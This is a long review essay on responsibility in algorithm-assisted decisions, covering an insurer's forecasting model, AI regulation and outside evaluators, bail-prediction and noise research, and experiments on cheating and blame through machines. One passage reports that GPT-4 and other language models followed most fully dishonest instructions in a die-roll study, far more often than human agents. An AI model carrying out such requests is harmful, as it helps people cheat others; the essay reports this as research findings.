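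Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). For a company just above the revenue threshold, the larger penalty is about 0.6% of annual revenue.

The act would not help the hip patient. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the protocols developers must publish and follow concern "catastrophic" risk. An insurer that buys a forecasting model is also not a frontier developer. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists duties to give auditors access and to publish audit results, but an auditor who checks a developer's protocols for catastrophic risk has no reason to open a patient's file.

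Two leading AI companies have also promised to give outside evaluators access. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress in AI capabilities in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His first proposal was that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as writing that they could check this "at the level of nuts and bolts". Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said his company would adopt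 it too.

These commitments are voluntary, and the evaluators' job is to check and report, so a company that broke its promise would mainly risk its reputation. The commitments also don't cover decisions about individuals. An evaluator inside Anthropic might discover that a model handles older patients' records badly, but would never see an insurer's quota.

The method would work better in the insurer's case than the rules do. An outsider with an employee's access could find out in an afternoon that the quota limits only overrides that grant days, which a patient could never work out from one refusal letter.

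Liability law could hold individuals responsible more directly. *Humans Outside the Loop* argues that contracts and existing liability rules distance the organisations that create AI products from the harm they cause and make it harder for injured people to get compensation. It proposes shifting liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it. At the insurer, the humans outside the loop would include the vendor, and the same reasoning extends to the executive and the manager who set the terms of the reviewer's work.

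### What a signature can still do

Defenders of independent reasons can accept most of what Green says about existing policies, because few of those policies require reasons that don't depend on the algorithm. Much of his evidence concerns people who see an output and decide whether to trust it, which is a different task from building a case from the chart. Green calls for research on written justifications for overrides, and he cites evidence that people work better with an algorithm when they make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. He describes the limits of improved oversight as an "open empirical question", although he doubts that better design would remove the problem.

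His objection to *Loomis* is also less damaging than it looks, because a forecast can change a decision by leading the reviewer to find her own reasons. For example, a forecast of 40 days might prompt her to reread the nursing notes and notice a fall she had missed.

Human review seems to have made a large difference in some cases. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a system that Michigan used to accuse people of unemployment fraud. An audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no human had reviewed them, compared with 44% when one had. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, and 44% is still a high error rate. But if human review caused the difference, removing the reviewers because they were unreliable would have made the accusations much less accurate.

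Prior approval is also vulnerable to motivated reasoning. The executive who wants the model would write the case for adopting it, or choose the people who do, and he has every motive to find the evidence convincing. Even an honest evaluation covers only patients in general. A model can pass every test and still be wrong about a particular patient, such as a woman who lives on the third floor without a lift, so someone has to be able to notice such cases.

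The two remedies can also support each other. If forty reviewers write honest notes, an auditor will see which patients clearly needed more days but did not get them after the month's overrides had run out. The reviewer is still a crumple zone if hers is the only name on the letter. The insurer could name her as responsible for the medical reasons and the executive as responsible for the model and the quota, and give the daughter phone numbers for both.

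### The algorithm as the default

Suppose the insurer runs the experiment that Green recommends. As in the earlier example, reviewers working alone give too few days to 13% of patients, and the model alone gives too few to 11%. Reviewers who see the model's forecast give too few to 12%. Seeing the forecast reduces the reviewers' errors, which counts in favour of adopting it. But the error rate is still slightly higher than the model's alone, so someone who cares only about errors will question whether the reviewers are needed.

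The best-known evidence for this position comes from bail decisions. Soon after an arrest, American judges decide whether a defendant awaits trial at home or in jail, and in New York the law required them to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model to predict failure to appear from information such as the current charge, criminal record and age, but no other demographic information.

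The judges released 48.5% of the people whom the model rated as the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. In a simulation, using the model to choose whom to release cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear. The researchers found that such gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities.

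These estimates depend on *unobserved outcomes*, because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. The model's users might assume that he would have behaved like released defendants with the same record, but the judge may have jailed him because of something the record leaves out, such as a threat he shouted in the courtroom.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem by comparing judges. Judges vary in leniency, but scheduling gives them broadly similar defendants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 14 miss court, while a strict judge releases 80 of 100 and 11 miss court. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and use the model to pick the 10 riskiest to jail. If 6 of those 10 missed court, then 8 of the remaining 80 did. The model's choices would therefore release as many people as the strict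 judge, with three fewer missing court. The researchers know the outcomes for all 90 defendants because the lenient judge released them all.

The comparison can show whom else to jail, but not what would happen if a court released people whom even lenient judges had jailed. The largest estimated gains therefore still depend partly on assumptions about those people, although Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges would have needed implausibly good private information to cancel out the gains.

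### Noise

People do worse than a formula partly because they are inconsistent. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use "noise" to mean unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. At one insurance company, executives expected two underwriters who priced the same risk to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%.

For a single case, the average squared error of a group of judges has two parts:

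mean squared error = (average judgment − right answer)² + variance of the judgments

Suppose the hip patient needs 20 days. The insurer's reviewers would give her 18 on average, with a standard deviation of 6, so their mean squared error is 2² + 6² = 40. The model forecasts 15 days every time, so its mean squared error is 5² = 25. By this measure, the model does better than a typical reviewer, even though the reviewers' average is closer to the 20 days she needs.

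The bail study contains an example of the same effect. Kleinberg and colleagues built a second model to predict what the judges would decide, and its release decisions were better than the judges' own. The model followed the judges' usual pattern but left out whatever else influenced them on a particular day. If the judges had been responding to valuable private information, leaving it out should have made the decisions worse.

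This view leads easily to making the algorithm's decision the default and asking for reasons only when someone departs from it. A reviewer who knows that the patient's son works nights can give that as a reason, but one who is tired or dislikes the patient has no acceptable reason to give. The law professor Andrew Woods goes further in his article "Robophobia", where he suggests keeping biased decision-makers out of the loop. EDRM's *Robophobia* (2022), a lawyer's commentary on the article, records its author's unease about excluding humans by default.

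### When the person knows something

More recently, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these did no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm. They seemed to use relevant private information more and to overreact less to striking events.

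A uniform cap on overrides would restrict judges who override well as much as the rest. An organisation that could identify its best overriders might let them override more often and the others less, but it would need many past decisions with known outcomes to tell skill from luck.

In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of decision. Georgia State University had tested an intensive advising programme in which software flagged students at risk and advisers chose from 20 types of help, such as correcting a student's schedule or suggesting career counselling. Of 1,037 students, 520 were randomly assigned to the programme, and their graduation rate rose by a reported 7%.

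The researchers found that, for five types of help, an adviser's choice was related to how the student later did, even after accounting for everything an algorithm could have known. They estimate that advisers had plausibly used knowledge of their own in two out of three interventions. The advisers' notes mention money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances that the software did not record.

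But passing the test can't prove expertise, as Schechtman and colleagues stress, because choices made without expertise might pass it too. If the help works, it would be related to later grades even if the adviser handed it out blindly. The researchers also could not compare the advisers with the software, because the original risk predictions were not available. And Georgia State was the only one of eleven institutions in the trial with significant benefits. Still, an adviser who meets students regularly can learn information the software doesn't have, while the insurer's reviewer never speaks to a patient and has only the chart.

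A compromise is to let the algorithm handle the cases it is sure about and leave the rest to people. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, examine two versions of this for loans and for predictions of reoffending. In one, the system hides an uncertain prediction and the person decides alone. In the other, it shows the prediction with a warning flag. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes-or-no prediction with probability *p* is

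H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 when *p* is 0.5, where uncertainty is greatest, and about 0.47 when *p* is 0.9. The organisation chooses a threshold above which the system hides or flags the prediction.

Sargeant and colleagues point out that a person given the doubtful cases cannot predict the future any better than the model can. Predictions also tend to be more uncertain for groups with little data, so hiding uncertain predictions would leave more members of these groups to unaided and variable human judgment. The researchers think flagging such predictions instead of hiding them is easier to defend under British discrimination law, but they are unsure whether it improves decisions.

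### Why an average gain may not be enough

Defenders of human reasons can reply that bail suits an algorithm unusually well, because the New York law named one thing to predict and the courts record whether it happens. The insurer's model predicts how long patients stay, which is not the same as how long they need care. The insurer also cannot see how a patient it refused would have done with two more weeks, or whether a patient who got them would have managed at home. Without the leniency comparison or something like it, a claim that the forecast beats the reviewers may depend on outcomes that nobody observed.

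The bail gains also come from a simulation in which the model's predictions determine who is released. Judges who receive a recommendation may ignore it or follow it selectively, so a court that uses the model only as advice could gain far less.

There are other ways to reduce noise. If three reviewers with the same habits judged the hip patient independently and the insurer averaged their answers, the variance would fall from 36 to 12 and the error from 40 to 16, below the model's 25. This would take three times as much of reviewers' time. A consistent error is also harder to escape than a noisy one, because appealing to the same model will produce the same number, while appealing a noisy decision may get the patient a better reviewer.

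Requiring reasons only for overrides also makes it more work to override the forecast than to follow it. A reviewer who wants to give the patient more days has to write a paragraph, while one who follows a forecast that is too short writes nothing. With forty files a day, that difference could decide many cases. Under a rule of independent reasons, reviewers have to make the same effort whether they follow the forecast or override it.

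Supporters of the default can answer that if the forecast is usually right, the extra effort will mostly produce worse decisions. This disagreement is partly factual and partly moral, since people differ over how many more errors they would accept so that each patient gets a reason specific to her.

### Questions that evidence could settle

1. Do people who chose a model excuse its errors more readily than people who inherited it? If they do, self-protection is at work. If people treat others worse through a machine even when they have nothing to defend, distance and lack of power explain more.

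2. Does having to write independent reasons lead reviewers to correct more of the wrong forecasts without spoiling the right ones? If it only produces longer notes, the main argument for the requirement is that patients can dispute them.

3. On the same cases, who makes fewer harmful errors: people alone, the algorithm alone, or both together? The answer has to include which patients suffer the errors, and has to deal with outcomes that nobody observes.

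4. Can an organisation tell in advance which overrides rest on real information? If the best overriders stay the best from year to year, or if their written reasons give them away, it can keep the good overrides and discourage the rest. Otherwise the case for a strict default is stronger.

5. When a decision turns out badly, does the name of a human reviewer draw blame and penalties away from the people who chose the system? Green and Elish expect that it does. If onlookers and courts blame the institution just as much, the signature costs the patient little.

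6. Do audits and prior approval lead institutions to withdraw bad models and lift bad quotas? If they mostly produce favourable reports, institutional oversight has the same weakness that Green finds in human sign-off.

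## Do people behave worse when an algorithm acts for them?

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran a series of experiments to test whether people cheat more when a machine reports their dice rolls for them. People who roll dice for a few cents have no earlier decision to defend, such as buying a model or signing a refusal. If they cheat more when the machine reports, the wish to justify a past choice cannot be the reason.

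### Ten rolls of a die

Participants watched ten rolls of a die in private and reported each result, earning one cent for every point they reported. Honest reports earn about 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earns 60. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways. In the second study, with 801 people, those offered a machine could choose whether to use it.

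| Who reported, and how | What the participant had to do | Honest in both studies | 95% interval, first study | 95% interval, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Report each roll | About 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Machine, explicit rules | State which number to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Machine, training data | Pick one of three example records: honest, sometimes inflated, or all sixes | About 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
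| Machine, goal dial | Set a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

The second study's machine figures cover only the people who chose to use a machine. About half did, however they had to instruct it. The researchers had expected the dial and the training data to attract more people, but neither did. People do not seem to have sought out a machine that took vague instructions, but many of those who had one used it to cheat. Dishonest people choosing the machine can't explain the pattern, because the first study assigned people at random and got almost the same results.

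Sorting people into honest and dishonest is a crude way to compare a dial with a list of rules, but the main differences remained when the researchers compared the numbers that people or their machines reported.

### Asking without saying so

To cheat with explicit rules, a participant has to write down that a roll of 2 should be reported as a 6, but with the dial she can ask for profit without specifying how the machine should get it. Köbis and colleagues argue that a vague instruction lets people take the money and still think well of themselves, much as the hidden payment did in the experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang.

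Honesty ranged from 75% to 15% across the three machine conditions, depending on how explicitly people had to ask for cheating. The task and pay were the same in all three, which suggests that handing the job to a machine was not enough by itself to make people cheat.

In a further study, 390 participants wrote instructions in their own words, once for a human agent and once for a machine, and also reported some rolls themselves. Participants said that about 25% of their instructions called for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. They did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans (p = 0.12), and outside raters who read the instructions saw no difference between the two.

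Vagueness doesn't explain all of the dishonesty, because honesty fell from 95% to 75% even with explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected. Perhaps it is easier to write a dishonest rule once, in advance, than to look at a 2 and type 6 repeatedly. Ordinary language also allows vague requests, such as "get me as much as you can", but most people did not use it to cheat. They had to compose such a hint themselves and then read it back, while people using a dial had a vague request ready-made. Outside raters judged 40% of the instructions dishonest, so some writers may also have hinted at more than they admitted.

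The comparison between machine and human agents had a slightly different result in a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that a 35% tax on it would go to the Red Cross. They intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. Each participant wrote instructions for both, so a wish to be consistent may have narrowed the gap.

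In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, Zoe Rahwan says that AI creates "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions". She means the cheat's distance from her own act, whereas Bauman described distance from the person harmed. The die game has no visible victim, so it cannot test whether distance from a victim matters. It fits the self-protection view at least as well, provided that view covers both a person's present self-image and her past decisions.

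### The words on the dial

The dial is vaguer than the list of rules, and it also has labels, one of which, "maximize profit", sounds respectable. In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues varied two features of the dial among 788 participants. Half could see a preview table of what the machine would report for ten example rolls at any setting, along with the total. Separately, half had a dial that ran from "maximize honesty" to "maximize cheating" instead of from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

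The preview did not reduce cheating, although it should have if people cheat with a dial because they don't know exactly what it will do. People with the preview chose an average setting of 4.28 on the scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.09 for people without it, and the difference was not significant. People with the preview had used it, since they tried out 7.5 settings on average, compared with 2.8 for people without it, and predicted the machine's reports more accurately.

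Labeling the dial with "honesty" and "cheating" lowered the average setting from 4.80 to 3.56. The share of people who chose the maximum fell from 31% to 20%, and the share who chose complete honesty rose from 11% to 30%.

Participants could therefore watch the machine turn a 2 into a 6 and still choose that setting, as long as nobody called it cheating. This narrows the explanation that vagueness lets people cheat. Even when they know what the machine will do, people seem to need only a way to ask for it without naming it as wrong. Bandura described the same thing as euphemistic labelling.

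But participants in a paid experiment may also have reasonably taken the label "maximize profit" as permission to choose a high setting. People who saw the neutral labels rated a high setting as more permissible (3.89 out of 5, against 3.26) and rated themselves as more honest, although they had taken more money. If some of them sincerely thought the rules allowed it, the 15% honesty rate in the *Nature* study overstates how many people were willing to cheat. Köbis and colleagues got similar results with other labels, from "not prioritize profit at all" to "fully prioritize profit", but those labels don't mention cheating either.

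Engelmann and colleagues also found that people underestimated how much the machine would earn them, especially when they had set the dial higher. But anyone who chose the top setting could only err by guessing too low, because the machine was already reporting ten sixes, so this pattern is not clear evidence of self-deception.

The result suggests that teaching the insurer's executive how the model works may not change what he asks it to do. Engelmann and colleagues cite the AI Act's requirement that deployers be able to interpret a system's output as an example of the belief that transparency helps, which their experiment tested. A settings screen could be fully transparent and still make it easy for him to choose short stays if the option is labelled "optimise length of stay", but he might hesitate if it were labelled "refuse more patients who cannot stand".

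### Who refuses a dishonest request

Human agents were less likely than GPT-4 to follow dishonest instructions. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the written instructions in the die game and paid them a bonus for doing so. The humans complied with 42% of the fully dishonest requests and GPT-4 with 93%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In the tax game, the figures were 26% for humans and 61% for GPT-4. Both almost always followed honest instructions.

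The other models in the study (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) also mostly complied. Newer systems have replaced all four, so the exact rates may no longer hold. Warnings reduced compliance, but a general reminder about fairness and integrity did less than a sentence at the end of the user's instructions that prohibited misreporting the die rolls. Using the more effective warning therefore requires someone to foresee the specific wrongdoing.

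The comparison applies straightforwardly to a forecasting model like the insurer's, because the model cannot refuse anything. If the executive told forty reviewers to send home patients who could not stand, some would probably object, but he can set a savings target for the model without making that request to any of them.

He could also buy the model with the best record of savings. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let participants choose an agent based on its past reports. The participants preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

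### Little room at the hotel desk

Setting the dial and choosing the training data resemble the work of an executive who sets goals or an engineer who picks data. The participants in *It's not my responsibility* (Jolly, Dunlop and colleagues, 2025) were closer to the reviewer's position. They dealt with customers through an algorithm that left them varying amounts of freedom.

Participants played customer service officers at an invented hotel and answered twelve emails. For each one, a system called SmartAnswer offered two replies. In one email, a guest who should have paid $160 after using her loyalty points complained that the hotel had charged her $300. One reply promised to refund the difference. The other said that she owed the full $300, even if her points had disappeared. Four of the twelve emails posed a dilemma like this, in which the reply that was better for the hotel's revenue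 was worse for the guest. A message from the manager told participants how much freedom they had in choosing replies and that bookings and revenue would count towards their performance.

In the first experiment, with 276 people, those with little freedom more often chose replies that cheated customers to benefit the hotel. In the second, with 256 people, those with little freedom felt less personally responsible for the harm their decisions did and assigned more of the responsibility to an authority, either a person or the technology itself.

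The first result has a competing explanation, because the manager's message in that experiment also told people with little freedom that it was in their "best interests" to keep to the system's options. They may have taken this as a threat or as a hint about which reply the manager wanted. The researchers removed that phrase for the second experiment.

The timing of the questions in the second experiment helps to distinguish people who felt little responsibility from the start from people who denied it later as an excuse. The registered plan was to ask about responsibility a quarter of the way through, before any dilemma had come up, and again at the end. Participants who already felt little responsibility the first time were not excusing something they had done to a guest.

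### Sharing a decision

Before computers took part in such experiments, economists knew that people act more selfishly when they decide together. Dana and colleagues ran a version of the dictator game in which the selfish option took effect only if two people both chose it. In this version, 65% of people chose it, compared with 26% of those who decided alone, though the samples were small.

In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) replaced one of the two people in the game with a computer. They ran it at the University of Jena with 399 people, mostly students. The deciders could take 6 units of money and leave a third person with 1, or make sure everyone got 5. Some decided alone, some with another person, and some with a computer that made the selfish choice as often as people had in earlier rounds. The unequal split took effect only if both partners chose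 it.

People with a computer partner felt no less responsible for the outcome than people with a human partner (a difference of 2.35 points on a scale from 0 to 100, p = 0.48). Neither guilt nor choices differed significantly. In online experiments that Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl report in *Algorithms as partners in crime*, people also decided much the same way whether a machine or another person could correct their decision.

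But Kirchkamp and Strobel's null result compares sharing a decision with a computer to sharing it with another person. In their game, people who shared the decision with another person felt 14 points less responsible than people who decided alone, and those who shared it with a computer felt slightly less responsible still. The comparison with deciding alone is more relevant to a reviewer who now works with a forecast, because she used to decide alone.

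This weaker feeling did not clearly lead people to behave worse. Selfish choices were somewhat more common when people shared the decision, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only about 60 decision-makers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten or fifteen percentage points.

In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave people $10 to divide with a stranger and let them have ChatGPT give the recipient a code needed for payment. Involving ChatGPT made the experiment much longer, but around 35% of people chose to do so, and they gave significantly less.

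People who chose to use ChatGPT may have already planned to give less, which would explain the gap in giving between users and non-users even if the AI had no effect. It explains less well why people who usually care about others were more likely to involve ChatGPT than selfish people were. Tontrup and Sprigman interpret this as a sign that keeping the money is a greater moral burden for generous people, who therefore have more reason to offload it. They also ran a control version with an ordinary program in place of ChatGPT. The cleanest test would compare everyone who could use ChatGPT with everyone who could use the program, whether or not they used it, because only chance would then determine who was in each group.

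An experiment published in 2019 did assign people at random. Workers in an online labour market entered data, graded another worker's entries and decided how to split a bonus with them. Some learned that a new procurement algorithm might carry out the split. Others learned that the organisers would average their decision with other graders' decisions, or pick one at random from a group of decisions that included theirs. Workers in the algorithm group were less generous. The other groups also had less influence over the outcome than if they had decided alone, so reduced influence alone does not explain the difference. But workers may have taken the words "procurement algorithm" as a sign that the employer wanted to save money, and responded to that instead.

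### Following orders, and having one button

Some experiments suggest that people feel worse when they have less choice. Maayan Malter's Behavioral Scientist article *“Just Following Orders” Doesn’t Let You Off the Hook Psychologically* describes five online studies he ran with Sonia Kim and Janet Metcalfe. In one scenario, participants imagined programming a self-driving car to protect either its passenger or five pedestrians, and someone then died. Some imagined choosing the rule themselves, and others imagined following their chief executive's order. Those who imagined following orders felt more culpable (a combination of responsibility, guilt and regret).

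The researchers had predicted the opposite, as did other participants who were asked how the two programmers would feel. The result was the same in hypothetical scenarios about mayors who had to decide how to reopen bars or ration tests during the pandemic.

It only partly contradicts Jolly and colleagues. Malter's participants faced a death and an order from a human boss, and had nothing to gain. Regret may also have raised their scores, since a person can regret obeying without thinking she mainly caused the outcome. The self-protection view is another possible explanation, since only those who chose the rule had a choice to defend. If so, the executive could feel less culpable for the insurer's refusals than the reviewer does.

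*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of choice in finer steps. In its simulation, 274 people watched over a delivery drone that got into trouble ten times. Each time, they had up to seven seconds to pick an action. An AI system either left all six actions available or greyed out those it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

People with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than everyone else, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The paper is inconsistent about whether people also shifted responsibility to the AI. Its abstract reports no change, but its results include a significant difference between people with one available action and those with six.

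An insurer might welcome this result, because it could remove most of a reviewer's options and she would still feel responsible. But the appearance of choice may be enough to make people feel responsible, so an option that makes no difference could leave her feeling guilty for something she could not change. In the last round, every action led to a crash, and people with several options still reported feeling responsible afterwards, although some had also crashed drones earlier through bad choices and may have had those in mind.

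### When the feeling is accurate

So far, lower felt responsibility has looked like a fault in the person or the system. It may also be correct. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer (2021), in *Theoretical, Measured, and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measured a person's causal share in a decision by how much of it the machine's advice leaves undetermined:

causal share = H(decision | advice) / H(decision)

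H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier for doubtful predictions. The share is 0 if the advice predicts the person's decision perfectly and 1 if it doesn't help predict the decision at all. If a bank's model recommends approving 50 of 100 loan applicants, and a loan officer approves those 50 and 3 of the others, her share is about 0.16.

Douer and Meyer asked people to classify items with the help of better and worse systems. People's sense of responsibility correlated strongly with the share of responsibility that the model predicted. But people who were bad at the task relied too little on a good system and took on more responsibility than was warranted.

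Kirchkamp and Strobel's participants also seem to have judged their own influence sensibly. When a computer decided in place of a participant's partner, the partner still received money but could not affect the payment. Participants felt 18.7 points more responsible for this partner's payment than for the payment of a partner who could make her own choice.

A reviewer who has used up her overrides is right to feel that her signature changes nothing, so a notice on her screen saying the decision is hers would be false. She could become more responsible only if the insurer let her make some of the decisions.

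The hotel workers had less excuse because, whatever their manager said about freedom, they chose the reply that determined whether the guest got her $140 back. A low causal share also doesn't excuse anyone from checking. A loan officer who examines every file carefully and agrees with the model each time scores 0, the same as one who never opens a file.

### From feeling to conduct, and from games to offices

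The situational view is right only if the algorithm makes people feel less responsible and feeling less responsible makes them behave worse. Few of these experiments measured both effects.

| Experiment | Conduct | Feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Köbis and colleagues | More cheating through machines, above all with a dial | Many questions about moral emotions, with no clear pattern |
| Engelmann and colleagues | Moral labels reduced cheating; the preview did not | Guilt low in every group |
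| Jolly and colleagues | More unethical replies with little freedom (first experiment) | Less personal responsibility with little freedom (second experiment) |
| Kirchkamp and Strobel | No significant difference | Less responsibility when sharing than when alone |
| Tontrup and Sprigman | People who involved ChatGPT gave less | People who saw the AI as more responsible involved it more |
| Malter, Kim and Metcalfe | Imagined only | More culpability when following orders |
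| Faas and colleagues | More correct actions when only one was available | Less responsibility when only one was available |

There is good evidence that some ways of using a machine make people behave worse, but weaker evidence that they do so because they feel less responsible. The labels in Engelmann's experiment changed what people did but not how guilty they felt. In Kirchkamp and Strobel's game, sharing the decision had no clear effect on what people did, although it changed how responsible they felt. Jolly and colleagues come closest to connecting feelings to actions, but they randomly assigned only the amount of freedom, not how responsible participants felt. Even if the participants who felt least responsible behaved worst, a third factor, such as carelessness about the task, could explain both.

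The participants were mostly online volunteers or students, and they could gain at most about 25 cents by cheating on the die. Köbis and colleagues cite earlier research in which cheating in such games predicted fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling. This suggests that the game identifies dishonest people, but it doesn't show that a dial would have the same effect on a physician. Concern for her licence and her patient might restrain her, but her quota and salary are much stronger incentives than a few cents. The games also had no regulator or angry relative who might punish participants, though Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, found that people escape punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person.

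Some workplace evidence comes from He, Ni and colleagues, who combined experiments with field data from the United States and China in *The Dark Side of Managing Human–AI Collaborations*. They conclude that managing people who work with AI can make leaders more inclined to think that right and wrong depend on the circumstances, and so more likely to behave unethically. The effect was weaker among leaders who strongly prefer definite answers. The research concerns people in an executive's or manager's position, but it examines how they supervise people who work with AI rather than how they hand decisions to a machine.

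An insurer could test its own managers more directly. It could give them all the same model and preview of its effects on past patients, but vary the wording on the settings screen. Half would set a target for "efficient stays" and half for "refusals of patients who still need help to stand". If the second group chose longer stays, the insurer would know that the wording had influenced its managers, regardless of how responsible they said they felt.

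## Do people accept and blame algorithms selectively?

Managers who choose a setting have not yet harmed anyone. After a decision goes wrong, they have a reason to defend themselves, and the algorithm is convenient to blame. If the self-protection view is right, people should blame an algorithm more for their own mistakes than for other people's, and follow its advice more readily when the advice suits them. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly with hypothetical cases.

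### My accident and yours

In the first of three preregistered studies in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, Dong and Bocian (2023) asked 391 Americans to imagine that a self-driving Tesla had hit a pedestrian after its owner chose the "Assertive" driving profile. Some participants imagined themselves as the owner, and the rest imagined someone called Alex. They rated how bad the owner should feel and how much blame the owner deserved, on a scale from −50 to 50. Their ratings averaged −32.6 when they were the owner and −36.0 when Alex was, a difference of 3.4 points.

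Participants also credited the car with slightly more agency when they imagined owning it (3.9 out of 7, compared with 3.5 when it was Alex's). Dong and Bocian treat agency as a stand-in for responsibility, and their analysis suggests that agency helps explain the leniency. But one of the agency questions was how well the car could feel what was happening around it, and people may think well of their own car without wanting to blame it. Dong and Bocian also acknowledge that they could not show whether the accident changed how people saw the car, because everyone also read about a car on the "Chill" profile that stopped in time.

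Their second study, with 587 people, came closer to a test of excuses. Participants imagined that they, or someone called Riley, had $10 to share with a stranger and asked an AI adviser called Delphi whether keeping $8 was ethical. Delphi approved in one version and disapproved in the other. These are the ratings when the person then kept the $8:

| Delphi's advice | Judging oneself | Judging Riley |
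|---|---|---|
| Keeping $8 is ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 |
| Keeping $8 is unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 |

With Delphi's approval, people judged themselves about 9 points more leniently than they judged Riley, but without it they judged themselves about 5 points more harshly. Dong and Bocian conclude that people go easier on themselves only when they can pass some responsibility to the AI.

If Delphi's approval simply shifted some of the responsibility to the AI, people should have judged Riley less harshly too. Instead, they judged Riley more harshly when Delphi had approved, which accounts for more than half of the reversal. The study also didn't measure how responsible people thought Delphi was, so the transfer of responsibility is inferred from the ratings.

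The third study, with 281 people, compared judgments of one's own group and another group, rather than of oneself and others. Participants judged a man or a woman who kept $8. When Delphi had approved, they rated someone of their own gender at −0.5 and someone of the other gender at −7.6. When the person had decided without Delphi, the ratings were −9.9 for their own gender and −8.6 for the other. The difference between these two patterns was statistically significant (p = 0.03) but small.

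### An AI colleague instead of a human one

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. They ran four experiments, none preregistered, with 1,801 people in total. In the first, participants imagined approving loans at a bank with one teammate, either an AI system or a human colleague. An audit then found that the team had discriminated against applicants, without saying which member had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 ("I am not responsible") to 100 ("I am responsible").

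People paired with an AI gave themselves 47.8 on average, compared with 40.8 for people paired with a colleague. The difference appeared in all four experiments, including one in which the team had only put wrong file numbers on applications. It ranged from 7 points to 13 or 14 (the paper gives two figures for the largest).

Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see the AI as having less freedom to choose. In their second experiment, this perception statistically accounted for 5.3 points of a 12.2-point gap. But participants rated freedom after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have chosen a rating that fitted the answer they had just given.

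The slider also makes participants divide a fixed amount of responsibility between themselves and the AI. A participant who thinks software cannot be responsible has to assign herself the full 100, even if she thinks the bank's managers are to blame. Answers in the first experiment varied more when the teammate was an AI, which suggests that people disagreed about whether an AI can be responsible at all.

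### Both can be true

The fourth experiment by Nyilasy and colleagues helps reconcile the two papers, because it varied both the teammate and the person being judged. Half of the 601 participants imagined being in the team, and the other half read about someone called Jo. The table gives the share of responsibility, out of 100, that they assigned to "you" or to Jo.

| Teammate | "You" | Jo |
|---|---|---|
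| AI system | 55.6 | 64.1 |
| Human colleague | 45.3 | 55.1 |

People took more responsibility when they worked with an AI than when they worked with a person, but they still took less than they assigned to Jo, as Dong and Bocian would predict. The two papers made different comparisons. For example, an insurance reviewer could blame herself more for an error made with a forecast than for one made with a colleague, and still blame herself less than she would blame another reviewer.

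The table does not support the idea that AI offers an especially good excuse. People favoured themselves over Jo by 8.5 points with an AI teammate and by 9.8 points with a human one, and the difference between those gaps was not significant. Dong and Bocian had no condition with a human adviser, so their participants might have used a friend's approval the same way they used Delphi's.

The AI's role may also matter. Delphi judged the exact act that the person was about to commit, so people could cite its judgment as justification. The bank's AI was a teammate whose contribution nobody described, so participants could not say that it had told them to discriminate. A forecast of 17 days is closer to Delphi's advice, although it does not address whether refusing care is right.

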